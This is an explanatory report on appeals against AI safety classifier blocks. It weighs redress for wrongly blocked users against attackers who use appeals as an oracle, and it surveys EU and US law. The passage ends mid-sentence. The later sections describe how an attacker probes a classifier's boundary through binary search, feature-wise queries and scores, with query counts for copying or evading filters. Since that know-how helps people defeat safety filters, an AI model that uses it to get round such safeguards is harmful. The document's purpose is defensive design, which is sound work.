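# Appeals against safety classifier decisions: giving redress without helping attackers evade the classifier

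## Safety classifiers, wrongful blocks and what an oracle is

A safety classifier is an automated system that judges whether a request, an AI model's output, a post or an account breaks a safety rule. AI companies run classifiers alongside their chatbots, for example to stop people from getting help with biological weapons, and social media platforms run them on users' posts. When a classifier flags a legitimate item (a false positive), someone loses an answer, a post or an account and has good reason to appeal. These appeals are harder to handle than appeals over a loan or a parking fine, because some of the people who appeal are trying to find out what the classifier lets through, and an honest reply gives them some of that information.

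### From score to verdict

A typical classifier gives each input a score, often an estimated probability that the content is harmful, and flags inputs that score above a threshold. Inputs that score exactly at the threshold form the decision boundary between what the classifier allows and what it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives (harmful items the classifier allows) but increases false positives (harmless items it flags), and raising it does the opposite.

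The operator chooses the classifier's threshold. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built filters of this kind for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives under fixed caps. On a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters added refusals in 0.38%, or about 19 conversations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a lower rate, 0.05%, for a successor system on live traffic. In that system, a classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, and only the second classifier can refuse.

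Operators sometimes choose to block requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched its model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that its classifier could not yet tell harmful queries from harmless ones. The company uses the term "safety margin" for content that it blocks even though it is very probably harmless. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier, which cut biology blocks by about 85% in its own tests, and said that some false positives would remain. A reviewer deciding whether a block was a mistake may therefore agree that the request was harmless and still find that the classifier did what its operator intended.

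### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people if harmful requests are rare enough. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier catches 95 of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,900, or about 1,000. About 1,000 of the roughly 1,095 flags, or 91%, are therefore mistakes.

In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *t* the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches and *f* the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly flags, the mistaken share of all flags is

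*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *tp*].

Halving the false positive rate to 0.05% still leaves about 500 of 595 flags wrong, or 84%. The rate would have to fall to roughly one in 10,500 before only half of the flags were wrong. The share of wrong flags depends just as heavily on *p*. With 1,000 harmful requests in the million instead of 100, it drops to about 51% even at the original false positive rate of 0.1%. Operators seldom know *p* precisely, because measuring it means labelling a large sample of unflagged traffic.

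So a single flag is weak evidence against the person who triggered it. That doesn't mean 91% of appeals deserve to succeed, because the calculation counts requests. People decide whether to appeal, and one determined attacker can account for hundreds of flags.

### Three decisions that people contest

The most common decision is to block or downgrade a request. On the Fable models, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, most blocks lead to a fallback, in which a less capable model answers and the user is notified. Some requests get no answer. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a person can be blocked over text they never typed. A single wrongful block usually means a worse answer and a few lost minutes. In some categories the user also pays for it, because Anthropic bills for certain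 refusals even when they arrive before any output. Some people are affected more than others, and a toxicologist may get the same false positive every working day. Users can contest only the blocks they know about, which is one reason it mattered that Anthropic agreed to make a set of hidden Fable 5 safeguards visible (Fortune, 2026).

Losing an account is far more serious. Anthropic lists repeated violations of its usage policy among the grounds for a ban, along with breaches of its terms of service and sign-ups from unsupported locations. A banned user loses the service for every purpose, including those that never triggered a classifier, and may be able to export only part of their data. When Anthropic puts an organization's account on hold, members in good standing lose access too. Bans for repeated violations are also subject to the base-rate problem. False positives are concentrated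 among people whose legitimate work resembles what the classifier is meant to block, so an operator that counted unreviewed flags as violations would ban some of them for doing their jobs.

Content removal is the decision with the longest record of appeals. Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) note in *AppealMod*, a study of ban appeals on Reddit, that moderation systems often err and that wrongful decisions can significantly harm users and platforms. Much of the harm from removing a post comes from the delay. A platform can restore a post about yesterday's election rally, but the people who would have read it yesterday have moved on. Removed posts are easier to review than blocked requests, however, because the post is complete and the reviewer can compare it with a published rule. By contrast, whether a question about a pathogen is harmful may depend on a purpose that its text doesn't mention.

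Wrongly granting an appeal also causes harm. A platform can take down a harmful post it has restored, but an AI company can't take back a dangerous answer after releasing it. If the company reinstates an attacker's account, the attacker can go on testing the filter.

### Contestability, explanation and feedback

Contestability is the ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered on the merits. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that individuals should have a right to contest AI decisions, in addition to regulation of whole systems. They model this right on due process, the legal principle that an authority must follow a fair procedure before it takes something away from a person. They sort schemes for contesting decisions along two axes. The first runs from rules, which fix details such as notice and deadlines in advance, to standards,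 which grant a right to contest and leave the details to whoever applies it. The second runs from schemes that provide only a procedure to those that also give people substantive grounds on which to win, as *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarizes the distinction. Anthropic's ban appeals are near the standards end of the first axis and the procedure-only end of the second: Anthropic offers a form and a possible investigation by its Safeguards team, but commits to no deadline and lists no grounds for reversal.

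There is fairly broad agreement on what a working appeals process needs. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. The submitters disagreed about whether contestability is a value in itself or a means to fairness and accountability, but the steps they described were compatible. People have to learn that a decision has been made about them and that they can contest it. They also need enough explanation to judge whether contesting is worthwhile, and a clear route to a review whose outcome reaches them.

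Explaining why a classifier blocked a request doesn't unblock it, so explanation is only one step in contesting a decision. Lyons and colleagues also distinguish contestability from what computer scientists call recourse, the ability to change a model's decision by changing the inputs. Recourse makes sense for a loan applicant, who can pay off a credit card and apply again, but it assumes the original decision was correct. It is hazardous for a safety classifier, because a list of changes that would get a flagged request allowed would also show attackers how to get a harmful one through. An appeal on the merits has an advantage here because it questions the decision without changing the input.

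Users of the Fable models who think a block was wrong can press "Send feedback". Anthropic says these reports help it narrow its safeguards, but it does not promise the sender a new decision through this process, and the request stays blocked.

Appeals can serve partly as feedback because, as Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out, a challenge to one decision can uncover errors across a system. But a successful challenge doesn't automatically lead to a wider fix. Lyons and colleagues describe the Australian "robo-debt" affair, in which the government automatically raised debts against welfare recipients by matching their payments with tax records. A tribunal overturned individual debts on grounds that applied to the whole scheme, but the government kept running it. The government conceded that the scheme was unlawful only after a class action, and many of the people affected had never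 contested their notices.

### Oracles

In cryptography, an oracle is any system whose answers an attacker can use, query by query, to learn something secret. The system doesn't have to disclose the secret, and its individual answers can look harmless.

The best-known example is an attack on a common way of sending secret keys to web servers, which Bleichenbacher described in 1998 in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS*. Before encrypting a message, the sender's software padded it to a fixed format that always began with the same two bytes. A server that decrypted a message and found the format wrong returned an error. An attacker who had intercepted someone else's encrypted message could send the server altered versions of it and note which ones drew the error. Every version that passed narrowed the range in which the original message could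 lie, until a single value remained. Each answer gave the attacker one bit of information, whether the format was correct, and in Bleichenbacher's tests between 300,000 and 2 million answers were enough to recover the message.

The attack's success depended on small differences in how a server reported failure. Bleichenbacher cites a check of three servers. One tested only the padding format. Another tested more but was still vulnerable because it sent different alerts for different failures. The third made every check, and its alerts revealed nothing. He concluded that "even sending out error messages can present a security risk". *New Attacks on PKCS#1 v1.5 Encryption* reports that the standard's maintainers revised it and that users who stayed with the old version received patches.

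Four years later Vaudenay, in *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding*, found the same kind of leak in a different family of encryption schemes, where an attacker could decrypt an eight-byte block with about 1,024 queries on average. Two of his observations also apply to appeals. The first is that silence may not prevent the leak. When a receiver discarded malformed messages without replying, he thought it reasonable to assume that an attacker could get the same bit of information from the missing activity. The second is that tolerating errors helps the attacker. Some protocols ended the session at the first padding error, which left the attacker very little room to guess. A protocol for mobile phones, where setting up a new session was resource-intensive, sent a warning and carried on, which made it a nearly ideal oracle.

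A safety classifier is an oracle in this sense, because the sender learns from a refusal or an answer which side of the classifier's boundary the input fell on. An appeals process adds another oracle, whose decisions may be slower but are probably more accurate and may come with reasons.

The remedies for padding oracles don't fully work for classifiers. Properly working software doesn't need to send malformed padding, so a server could make all its errors look alike with little inconvenience to honest users. But people whose legitimate requests a classifier has blocked need to know about the block and, if they appeal, the result. Cryptographers could also move to schemes with security proofs, but no such proofs exist for widely used machine-learning methods, according to NIST (2025), the US standards agency. An operator can limit how much its classifier and appeals reveal, but it can't give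 people answers without revealing something.

### What the prober is after

Probing means sending inputs to a classifier to learn from its answers, and people do it with two aims. Model extraction is building a working copy of the classifier from its answers, though NIST uses the term more broadly for any attempt to extract information about a model. Evasion is finding a harmful input that the classifier allows. Both are possible with only query access, which is the ability to submit an input and see the classifier's answer.

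Someone building a copy of the classifier needs its decisions on many varied inputs. Each appeal adds only one labelled example, though it may be a valuable one, since contested cases tend to lie close to the boundary. Evasion takes only one success, so a granted appeal can be all an attacker needs, and a refusal that names the offending phrase is the next most useful outcome. Extracting a copy can also help with evasion, because an attacker with a good copy can search it for gaps without the operator seeing any of the attempts.

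Honest appellants want much the same information as attackers. A pharmacologist's question about snake venom, for example, might fall back to a weaker model. The question is reasonable, since Anthropic itself mentions captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of venom. The pharmacologist writes in to explain the research and ask what set off the filter and whether a narrower version would be acceptable. A person looking for a route to a toxin would take care to write the same letter, since Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. The two also behave alike before they appeal. Anthropic tells users who want to return to a Fable model after a block that editing the message before retrying often helps. This is sensible advice for the pharmacologist, but someone probing the classifier also edits and retries.

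The wording of an appeal is therefore poor evidence of who sent it. Better evidence has to come from the account's history, a verified identity or employer, or a pattern visible across a long series of attempts.

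## What the law requires a service to explain and review

An operator that can't tell honest appellants from attackers might prefer to explain nothing to either. In the European Union, whether that is lawful depends on what kind of service the operator runs and what it has done to the user. The relevant laws are the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online intermediaries; the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data; and the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose.

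### Notice and reasons under the Digital Services Act

The final text of the DSA, available from the Council of the EU, adds duties in layers. A few duties cover every intermediary service. More apply to hosting services, which store information supplied by users at their request. Online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' information to the public, have further duties, though small firms are exempt from most of these.

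Every intermediary must describe in its terms any restrictions on what users supply and its moderation tools, including algorithmic decision-making. An operator therefore can't keep the existence of a moderation classifier secret. All but small firms must also publish a yearly report with indicators of how accurate their automated tools are and how often they may err.

Article 17 requires hosting services to give a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when they restrict a user because the user's information is illegal or breaks their terms. The duty covers removing or demoting content, cutting off payments, suspending the service in whole or in part, and suspending or closing an account. It also covers shadow bans, in which a platform hides someone's posts without their knowledge. The statement must reach the user no later than the day the restriction starts, provided the service has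 contact details. It has to include:

- what the service has restricted and, where relevant, for how long
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
- whether automated tools detected the content or took part in the decision
- the law or contract term at issue, and why the content breaches it
- how to contest the decision

Under this list, a service does not have to disclose a classifier's score or threshold, or explain what change would have got the content through. Information must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances", and an operator could argue that the risk of evasion is one of those circumstances. But the statement must also let the user contest the decision effectively, so a bare notice that content "violated our policies" is not enough, however good the security argument is. Online platforms must also send their statements, without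 personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Attackers can read that database, which is a good reason to write every statement on the assumption that they will.

The Act exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content", or spam, from the duty to give reasons. The recitals (the explanatory notes at the front of an EU law) mention bots and fake accounts as typical of it. This is the only exception in Article 17 aimed at people who manipulate a service, and it's narrow. It doesn't cover someone testing a filter for a way to get instructions for making a toxin, even if the operator is certain what they are doing, because they aren't distributing commercial content.

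### Complaints, outside review and abuse of the process

Article 20 applies only to online platforms. A platform must let users complain electronically and free of charge for at least six months after telling them about a decision. It can't demand legal arguments or other formalities. It must give a reasoned decision, made under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". A second classifier could therefore sort complaints but not decide them alone. The Act requires platforms to handle complaints in a timely way but sets no deadline in days.

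Article 20 also requires a platform to reverse its decision without undue delay if a complaint gives sufficient grounds to conclude that the content is legal and within the terms. A platform that keeps a safety margin, but whose terms prohibit only harmful material, would therefore have to restore a harmless post that fell inside the margin. To keep the margin, it would need to write the broader restriction into its terms, which the Act requires it to apply proportionately and with regard to users' fundamental rights.

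Users can also take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, under Article 21. They pay nothing or a nominal fee. The platform pays the body's fees if the user wins, and a user who loses doesn't have to cover the platform's costs unless they manifestly acted in bad faith. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex cases, and its decision doesn't bind either party. Someone probing the classifier could therefore get a second opinion at little or no charge, but very slowly. Evidence is a harder problem, because a platform defending a block may want to show the body details that it kept from the user. Article 21 contains no procedure for that, though a body's own rules might.

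To limit abuse, Article 23 requires platforms to stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" ones. The suspension must follow a warning and last for a reasonable period. When deciding whether to suspend someone, platforms must consider how many unfounded complaints the person has filed, what share of the total these make up, how serious the misuse is and, where they can identify it, the person's intention. They must also set out the policy in their terms, with examples.

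This will stop people who flood the system with nonsense, but probably not a competent attacker. According to the recitals, a complaint is manifestly unfounded only if a layperson could tell it was unfounded without any substantive analysis. An attacker's plausible letter about venom research won't fall into that category. The platform can still suspend the account for breaking its terms, but the user can contest the suspension too.

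### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR applies whether or not a service hosts content. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

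A related provision, Article 15(1)(h), entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". How much an organisation must disclose was unclear until the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in 2025.

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman in Austria a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment firm, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. When she asked how, the firm told her little more than that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, yet the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled that the firm had to explain more, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the firm had already done enough. She challenged this decision, and a second court appointed an expert, who thought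 she should receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after her own so that she could check the answer.

The Court of Justice took a different view, holding that people have a genuine right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A service can't withhold the explanation because its system is complex. But a mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't satisfy the duty, because most people couldn't use either. This is mostly good news for an operator with a classifier to protect, since the explanation doesn't have to include the full algorithm.

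The ruling's words "actually applied" also rule out a vague or misleading explanation. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. For a safety block, this kind of counterfactual explanation carries the same hazard as recourse, but the Court offered it as one acceptable option and didn't require it.

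The judgment may also give users another way to obtain a score. The Court noted that the woman could use her general right of access to obtain the firm's credit profile of her, because personal data includes data that an organisation generates itself. By the same reasoning, users could be entitled to obtain the flags and scores that an AI company stores against their accounts. An operator that shows users only a yes or no should therefore check what it keeps in its records.

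### How the Court weighs trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied access whenever disclosure would endanger a business secret, but the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. An organisation that believes an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then balances the interests and decides how much the person may see. The person may be shown only part of the information, but these concerns should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information".

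The ruling didn't deal with attackers. An operator withholding details of a bioweapons filter could argue that the design is a trade secret, or that disclosure would endanger the rights of others, which the GDPR also recognises as a reason to limit disclosure. The same procedure would probably apply to both arguments. The operator may be able to keep the details from the user but not from the regulator, and it can't make the final decision about what to withhold.

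All of this depends on Article 22 applying, and it probably doesn't apply to one blocked prompt. The GDPR's examples of significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and automated recruitment. A person who loses a single answer, or gets it from a weaker model, has suffered much less. An automatic ban from a tool that someone uses for work every day is more likely to qualify. The Court didn't rule on how serious an effect must be, but the case concerned a €10 phone contract.

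A ban may still fall under Article 22 if a human is involved in the decision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can be an automated decision if a third party draws strongly on it. A service would have a weak defence if its reviewer routinely approved whatever the classifier recommended.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to a clear explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on a high-risk system listed in Annex III and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't cover systems for critical infrastructure, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

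On paper, Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026, but it's doubtful that anyone can make much use of the right before December 2027, because the article that determines which systems count as high-risk has been postponed. An amending law, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* identifies as Regulation 2026/1744, took effect a few days before the general application date and delayed the rules for high-risk systems. For Annex III systems, the new date is 2 December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* states that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, so it doesn't affect Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

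The date hardly matters for safety classifiers, because Annex III doesn't cover content moderation or the filtering of chatbot requests. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists fields it does cover, including biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. A user whose prompt is blocked almost certainly can't use Article 86, though a rejected job applicant might use it against an employer's screening software.

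### Does a blocked prompt count as content moderation?

The DSA defines content moderation as action against illegal or rule-breaking information "provided by recipients of the service". The definition explicitly includes suspending or closing an account. Whether it includes refusing to answer a prompt depends on what counts as information the user provided.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service for prompts, because users write them and the service stores them in a conversation history that users expect to return to. They make the same case for custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users build with their own instructions and files. They accept that the model's answers are not user content. They also cite the opposing view of Hacker and colleagues that generative models fall outside the hosting definition altogether,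 because the model, not the user, produces the text.

Even on the broader view, an ordinary block doesn't fit Article 17 well. The prompt usually stays in the user's history, where they can still read it. The service withholds an answer that doesn't exist yet and that the user never provided. A user could reply that refusing to answer suspends the service "in part". That seems a stretch for one request, though it would reasonably describe shutting someone out of a model for a month. Article 17 also applies only when the service acts because the content is illegal or breaks its terms, and a block inside a safety margin may rest on neither ground. So users probably have the least legal protection against the decision that safety classifiers make most often.

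A ban, by contrast, requires a statement of reasons if the assistant is a hosting service and closes the account over what the user typed. The user has a right to an internal complaint only if the service is also an online platform, and private chats don't meet that definition because they don't reach the public. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that publicly listed custom GPTs do meet it, but that conversations shared by link don't yet, because no public directory lists them. Taking down a public custom GPT is therefore the clearest case of content moderation by an AI developer, and it closely resembles removing a post from a social network.

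Anthropic's position fits this reading, since the company seems not to regard an ordinary blocked prompt as moderation under the DSA. That is its own interpretation of its duties, and regulators don't have to accept it. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers Claude.ai and says that "some aspects" of it fall within the Act. The overview doesn't list those aspects, but it describes blocking illegal web addresses through Anthropic's search provider and taking action against accounts. It discusses prompt classifiers separately, among protections that also apply to parts of Claude.ai outside the Act. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) offers banned users an appeal without limiting it to features that fall under the DSA.

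### ChatGPT and other assistants

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* describes it as the first generative AI service in the Act's strictest tier. The extra obligations start in January 2027. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that OpenAI could face fines of up to 6% of global revenue if it fails to comply.

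*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists obligations that concern the system as a whole: risk assessments, mitigation measures, independent audits, data access for researchers and transparency reports. None of these gives an individual a right to contest a block. Article 17 applies only to hosts and Article 20 only to platforms, and the Commission designated ChatGPT as neither. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that search engines are hosting services too, but acknowledge that scholars haven't reached a consensus.

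It is also unclear how far the designation extends into ordinary chat. OpenAI declared 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, and the Commission calls the product a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function is arguably a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If so, OpenAI might have to examine whether its filters block too much legitimate speech, because the assessment covers effects on fundamental rights. That could help blocked users as a group, but it wouldn't give individual users a review.

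Assistants inside social networks may have different duties. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* cites a Commission source who said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT were part of a social network, as Grok is part of X. Removing an assistant's replies looks much more like conventional moderation when those replies appear as public posts. Lorente and Gardhouse make a similar point about Meta, whose chatbot has let people share conversations publicly. A developer that adds a public feed or gallery to a private assistant may therefore have to run a complaints system.

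### What US law requires

No general federal law in the United States requires a private company to explain or review a blocked prompt or a ban. Constitutional due process restrains the government, not private companies, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability when they restrict material in good faith. The law does require specific reasons in some other fields. For example, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant why.

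Texas passed a law in 2021 that requires the largest social media platforms to notify users of removals and hear appeals, but industry groups challenged it, and in 2024 the Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts. The law covers platforms where users communicate with one another, so it probably doesn't apply to a private chatbot. American users can generally hold a service only to what it has promised. A company that advertises an appeals process and doesn't run one could face action by the Federal Trade Commission for deceiving consumers.

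### Duties by type of decision in the EU

| Decision | Notice owed | Review owed | Room for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blocked or downgraded prompt | Probably no individual notice; a service under the DSA must describe its restrictions in its terms | Probably none | Wide, though stored scores may be open to a GDPR access request |
| Account ban by a host that isn't an online platform | Statement of reasons | No DSA complaint system; GDPR rights may apply | The service can withhold scores and thresholds, but not the rule, the main facts or the use of automation |
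| Account ban by an online platform | Statement of reasons | Free complaint for six months, with staff supervising the decision; optional outside body | As above, but the answer to the complaint also needs reasons |
| Removal of a public post or public custom chatbot | Statement of reasons, with a copy in the public database | Same as for a platform ban | Same as for a platform ban |
| Removal of spam by an online platform | None under Article 17 | Article 20 has no matching exception | Wide until the user complains |
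| Fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved | Human intervention and a chance to contest, where the decision rests on contract or consent | A regulator or court decides what the person may see |

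## How much each kind of answer reveals about the classifier

Where the law lets an operator choose what a blocked person sees, that choice affects how quickly an attacker can learn about the classifier. The operator can return only a yes or no, name a rule, show a score or pass the case to a human reviewer. Information theory provides a common unit for comparing these answers, the bit, which is the amount of information in the result of one fair coin toss.

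### Counting bits

An answer with *k* possible values reveals at most log₂(*k*) bits on average. An answer of "allowed" or "blocked" therefore reveals at most 1 bit. Adding a third answer, "under review", raises the limit to log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits. A score from 0 to 1 with two decimal places has 101 possible values, so its limit is about 6.7 bits.

Most answers reveal much less than the one-bit maximum because the sender could have guessed them. If a classifier blocks one in 200 ordinary requests, the verdict on a randomly chosen one reveals about 0.045 bits. To learn close to a full bit, an attacker has to pick inputs whose verdicts are hard to predict, and these tend to lie near the decision boundary.

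The simplest example is a filter that takes a number between 0 and 1 and blocks everything above a hidden threshold. The attacker first submits 0.5. If the filter blocks it, the threshold must be lower, and the attacker tries 0.25 next. Each answer halves the range in which the threshold could lie. After ten answers the range is 1/1,024 wide, and after 20 it is about a millionth wide. In general, finding the threshold to within ε takes about log₂(1/ε) yes-or-no answers. No method can do better in the worst case, because ten such answers have only 1,024 possible combinations.

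This search works so well because the attacker sees each answer before choosing the next input. If the attacker had to submit all ten inputs at once, the best strategy would be to space them evenly, which would leave a range 1/11 wide.

If each answer reveals at most *I* bits, the attacker needs at least log₂(1/ε)/*I* answers. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) tested this relationship in attacks on seven language models. The attacks took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the model's answer, about a hundred when the service also showed word probabilities, and a few dozen when it showed the model's full reasoning. Doubling the estimated leakage roughly halved the number of queries, but only for attackers who adapted to what they saw.

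In their version of the formula, ε is the attacker's chance of failing. The formula can't give a strict minimum in every case, since one clear answer can settle a yes-or-no question. Their measurements are better evidence than the formula that more detailed answers make attacks easier.

### Filters with many features

Real filters weigh many features. A linear filter multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and blocks anything whose total exceeds a threshold. The decision boundary is a straight line with two features and a flat plane with three. An attacker has to work out every weight to copy the filter.

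Lowd and Meek (2005) proved in *Adversarial Learning* that yes-or-no answers are enough. The attacker starts with one input that the filter allows and one that it blocks. The verdict changes somewhere between the two, so the attacker can find a point close to the boundary and run the halving search from there, one feature at a time. The number of queries per feature grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. At ten answers per feature, a filter with 1,000 features would take roughly 10,000 answers.

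The method needs features that can vary smoothly. A word is either in an email or not, and Lowd and Meek proved that for such features, even finding out whether a given word matters can be computationally intractable. But a spammer can get a message through without knowing the weights, and wants to change it as little as possible. Lowd and Meek found a way to do this with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of queries it takes grows as a power of the number of features, which is far slower than exponential growth.

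They tried this method on two spam filters that they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. When the simulated spammer could change any of 1,000 common words, the median attack took about 25,000 queries against one filter and 10,000 against the other. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the medians were 261,000 and 119,000. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the spammer never found a word that changed the verdict, so the attack couldn't start. These counts aren't a reliable safety margin, because Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse and expected that a spammer who knew the field could succeed with far fewer queries.

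### What a score adds

Some services show users the probability behind a verdict. Logistic regression, one of the simplest models that calculate one, turns the weighted sum of the features into a probability *p*. Rearranging its formula gives

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₔ*x*ₔ + β.

The attacker chose the feature values *x* and can read *p* from the answer, so the only unknowns are the *d* weights and the constant β. Each score gives one linear equation in these unknowns, and *d* + 1 linearly independent equations are enough to solve for them.

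In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues tested this on a set of small models. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most to copy a model, and their copies agreed with the originals on every input they tried. Answering in batches wouldn't have slowed them down, because this attack doesn't use earlier answers to choose later inputs.

With labels alone, recovering the same models took about 2,050 queries on average, or 50 times as many. This ratio fits the bit count well, since 50 labels carry at most 50 bits, while a score with 16 significant digits, which Amazon's prediction service returned at the time, can carry about 53. A copy that agreed with the original on just over 99% of inputs took only 827 labels. The gap was wider for models that sort inputs into several classes, which took about 260 queries with scores and 26,000 with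 labels.

Rounding the scores to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three places weakened it, but it still did far better than attacks that used only labels. A message such as "87% likely to be harmful" therefore reveals much more about the classifier than a plain refusal does. So does any stored score that a user obtains through a GDPR access request.

Modern safety classifiers are far larger than these models, and a few dozen scores are not enough to recover billions of weights. The exact counts therefore don't apply to modern classifiers, but scores are still likely to help an attacker much more than labels do.

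### Categories and delays

If a service tells blocked users which of ten rules they broke, there are 11 possible answers, including "allowed", so the limit is about 3.5 bits per answer. The actual amount is usually closer to what a plain "allowed" or "blocked" label reveals, because the sender can often guess the rule. Someone who asks how to grow a pathogen learns almost nothing from the word "biology". The category is more useful to an attacker who has disguised a biology question as something else, because it confirms that the classifier detected the biology despite the disguise.

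Response times can also leak information. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes a method that uses only a model's processing time to find inputs that fool it. A two-stage safety system, such as the one Cunningham and colleagues built, could have a similar weakness. If escalated requests took measurably longer, senders would learn which requests the first classifier had flagged, even when the second one allowed them. With appeals, a reply within seconds suggests that software made the decision, and a reply after four days suggests that a person did.

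One remedy is to delay fast replies so that they take as long as slow ones. *Mirage* (2026) does this for a different timing leak, in the memory that language-model services share between users, where a single measurement reveals at most a few bits. In the worst case, everyone waits as long as the slowest request would take. People may accept a delay of a fraction of a second, but few would accept a four-day wait on a simple appeal just to hide how the operator handled it.

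| What the sender sees | Limit per answer | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed or blocked | 1 bit | About 2,050 answers copied a small linear model in the tests by Tramèr and colleagues |
| Allowed, blocked or under review | 1.6 bits | Depends on how the operator picks cases for review |
| Allowed, or blocked under one of ten named rules | 3.5 bits | Often little more than a plain label, unless the rule comes as a surprise |
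| Score to two decimal places | 6.7 bits | Less than a full score, but far more than a label |
| Score to 16 digits | About 53 bits | About 41 answers copied the same small models |
| Response time | Depends on how finely the sender can measure it | Can reveal a hidden stage of the process |

### Scores and the people in the training data

Scores can also expose people whose conversations the operator used for training. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (Hughes, Jha and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who already has the text of a conversation and wants to know whether it was in a classifier's training data. If the classifier detects users in distress, confirming that a person's conversation was in the training data would reveal that the operator had labelled it as a sign of distress.

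The attacker compares the classifier's score for a conversation with that of a second classifier trained on similar data. If the first is much more confident than the second, it has probably memorised the conversation. Hughes and colleagues found that this signal was strongest for ambiguous conversations near the decision boundary, where a classifier would otherwise rarely be confident. By concentrating on those, they identified 19% of the distress conversations that were in the training data, while wrongly picking out 5% of those that weren't. This was 3.5 times as many as the best existing method found on its own.

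They tested only classifiers they had trained themselves, on at most a few thousand examples, and the attacker could see full probabilities. They note that commercial systems may reveal less, partly because many give coarser outputs. Adding a little random noise to the scores made the attack slightly less accurate and lowered the classifier's own accuracy by less than one percentage point. More noise gave more protection, but the amount needed varied between models.

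This matters for appeals because an operator may want to retrain its classifier on the mistakes people report. Those cases tend to be ambiguous, which makes them the kind of example a classifier is most likely to memorise. In these experiments, duplicating rare examples to give them more weight made the leak worse, while adding paraphrased versions reduced it. An operator that retrains on appeals has good reason to paraphrase them first and to keep scores out of its replies.

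### Which cases to send to review

An operator can abstain on some requests instead of giving an immediate verdict, for example by sending them to a human reviewer. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) shows that the best choice of which requests to abstain on depends on what the attacker already knows.

His main example is a bank's fraud filter that gives each transaction a risk value between 0 and 1 and accepts those below a hidden threshold. The bank can send 30% of transactions to review, and Gaikwad compares two rules for choosing them:

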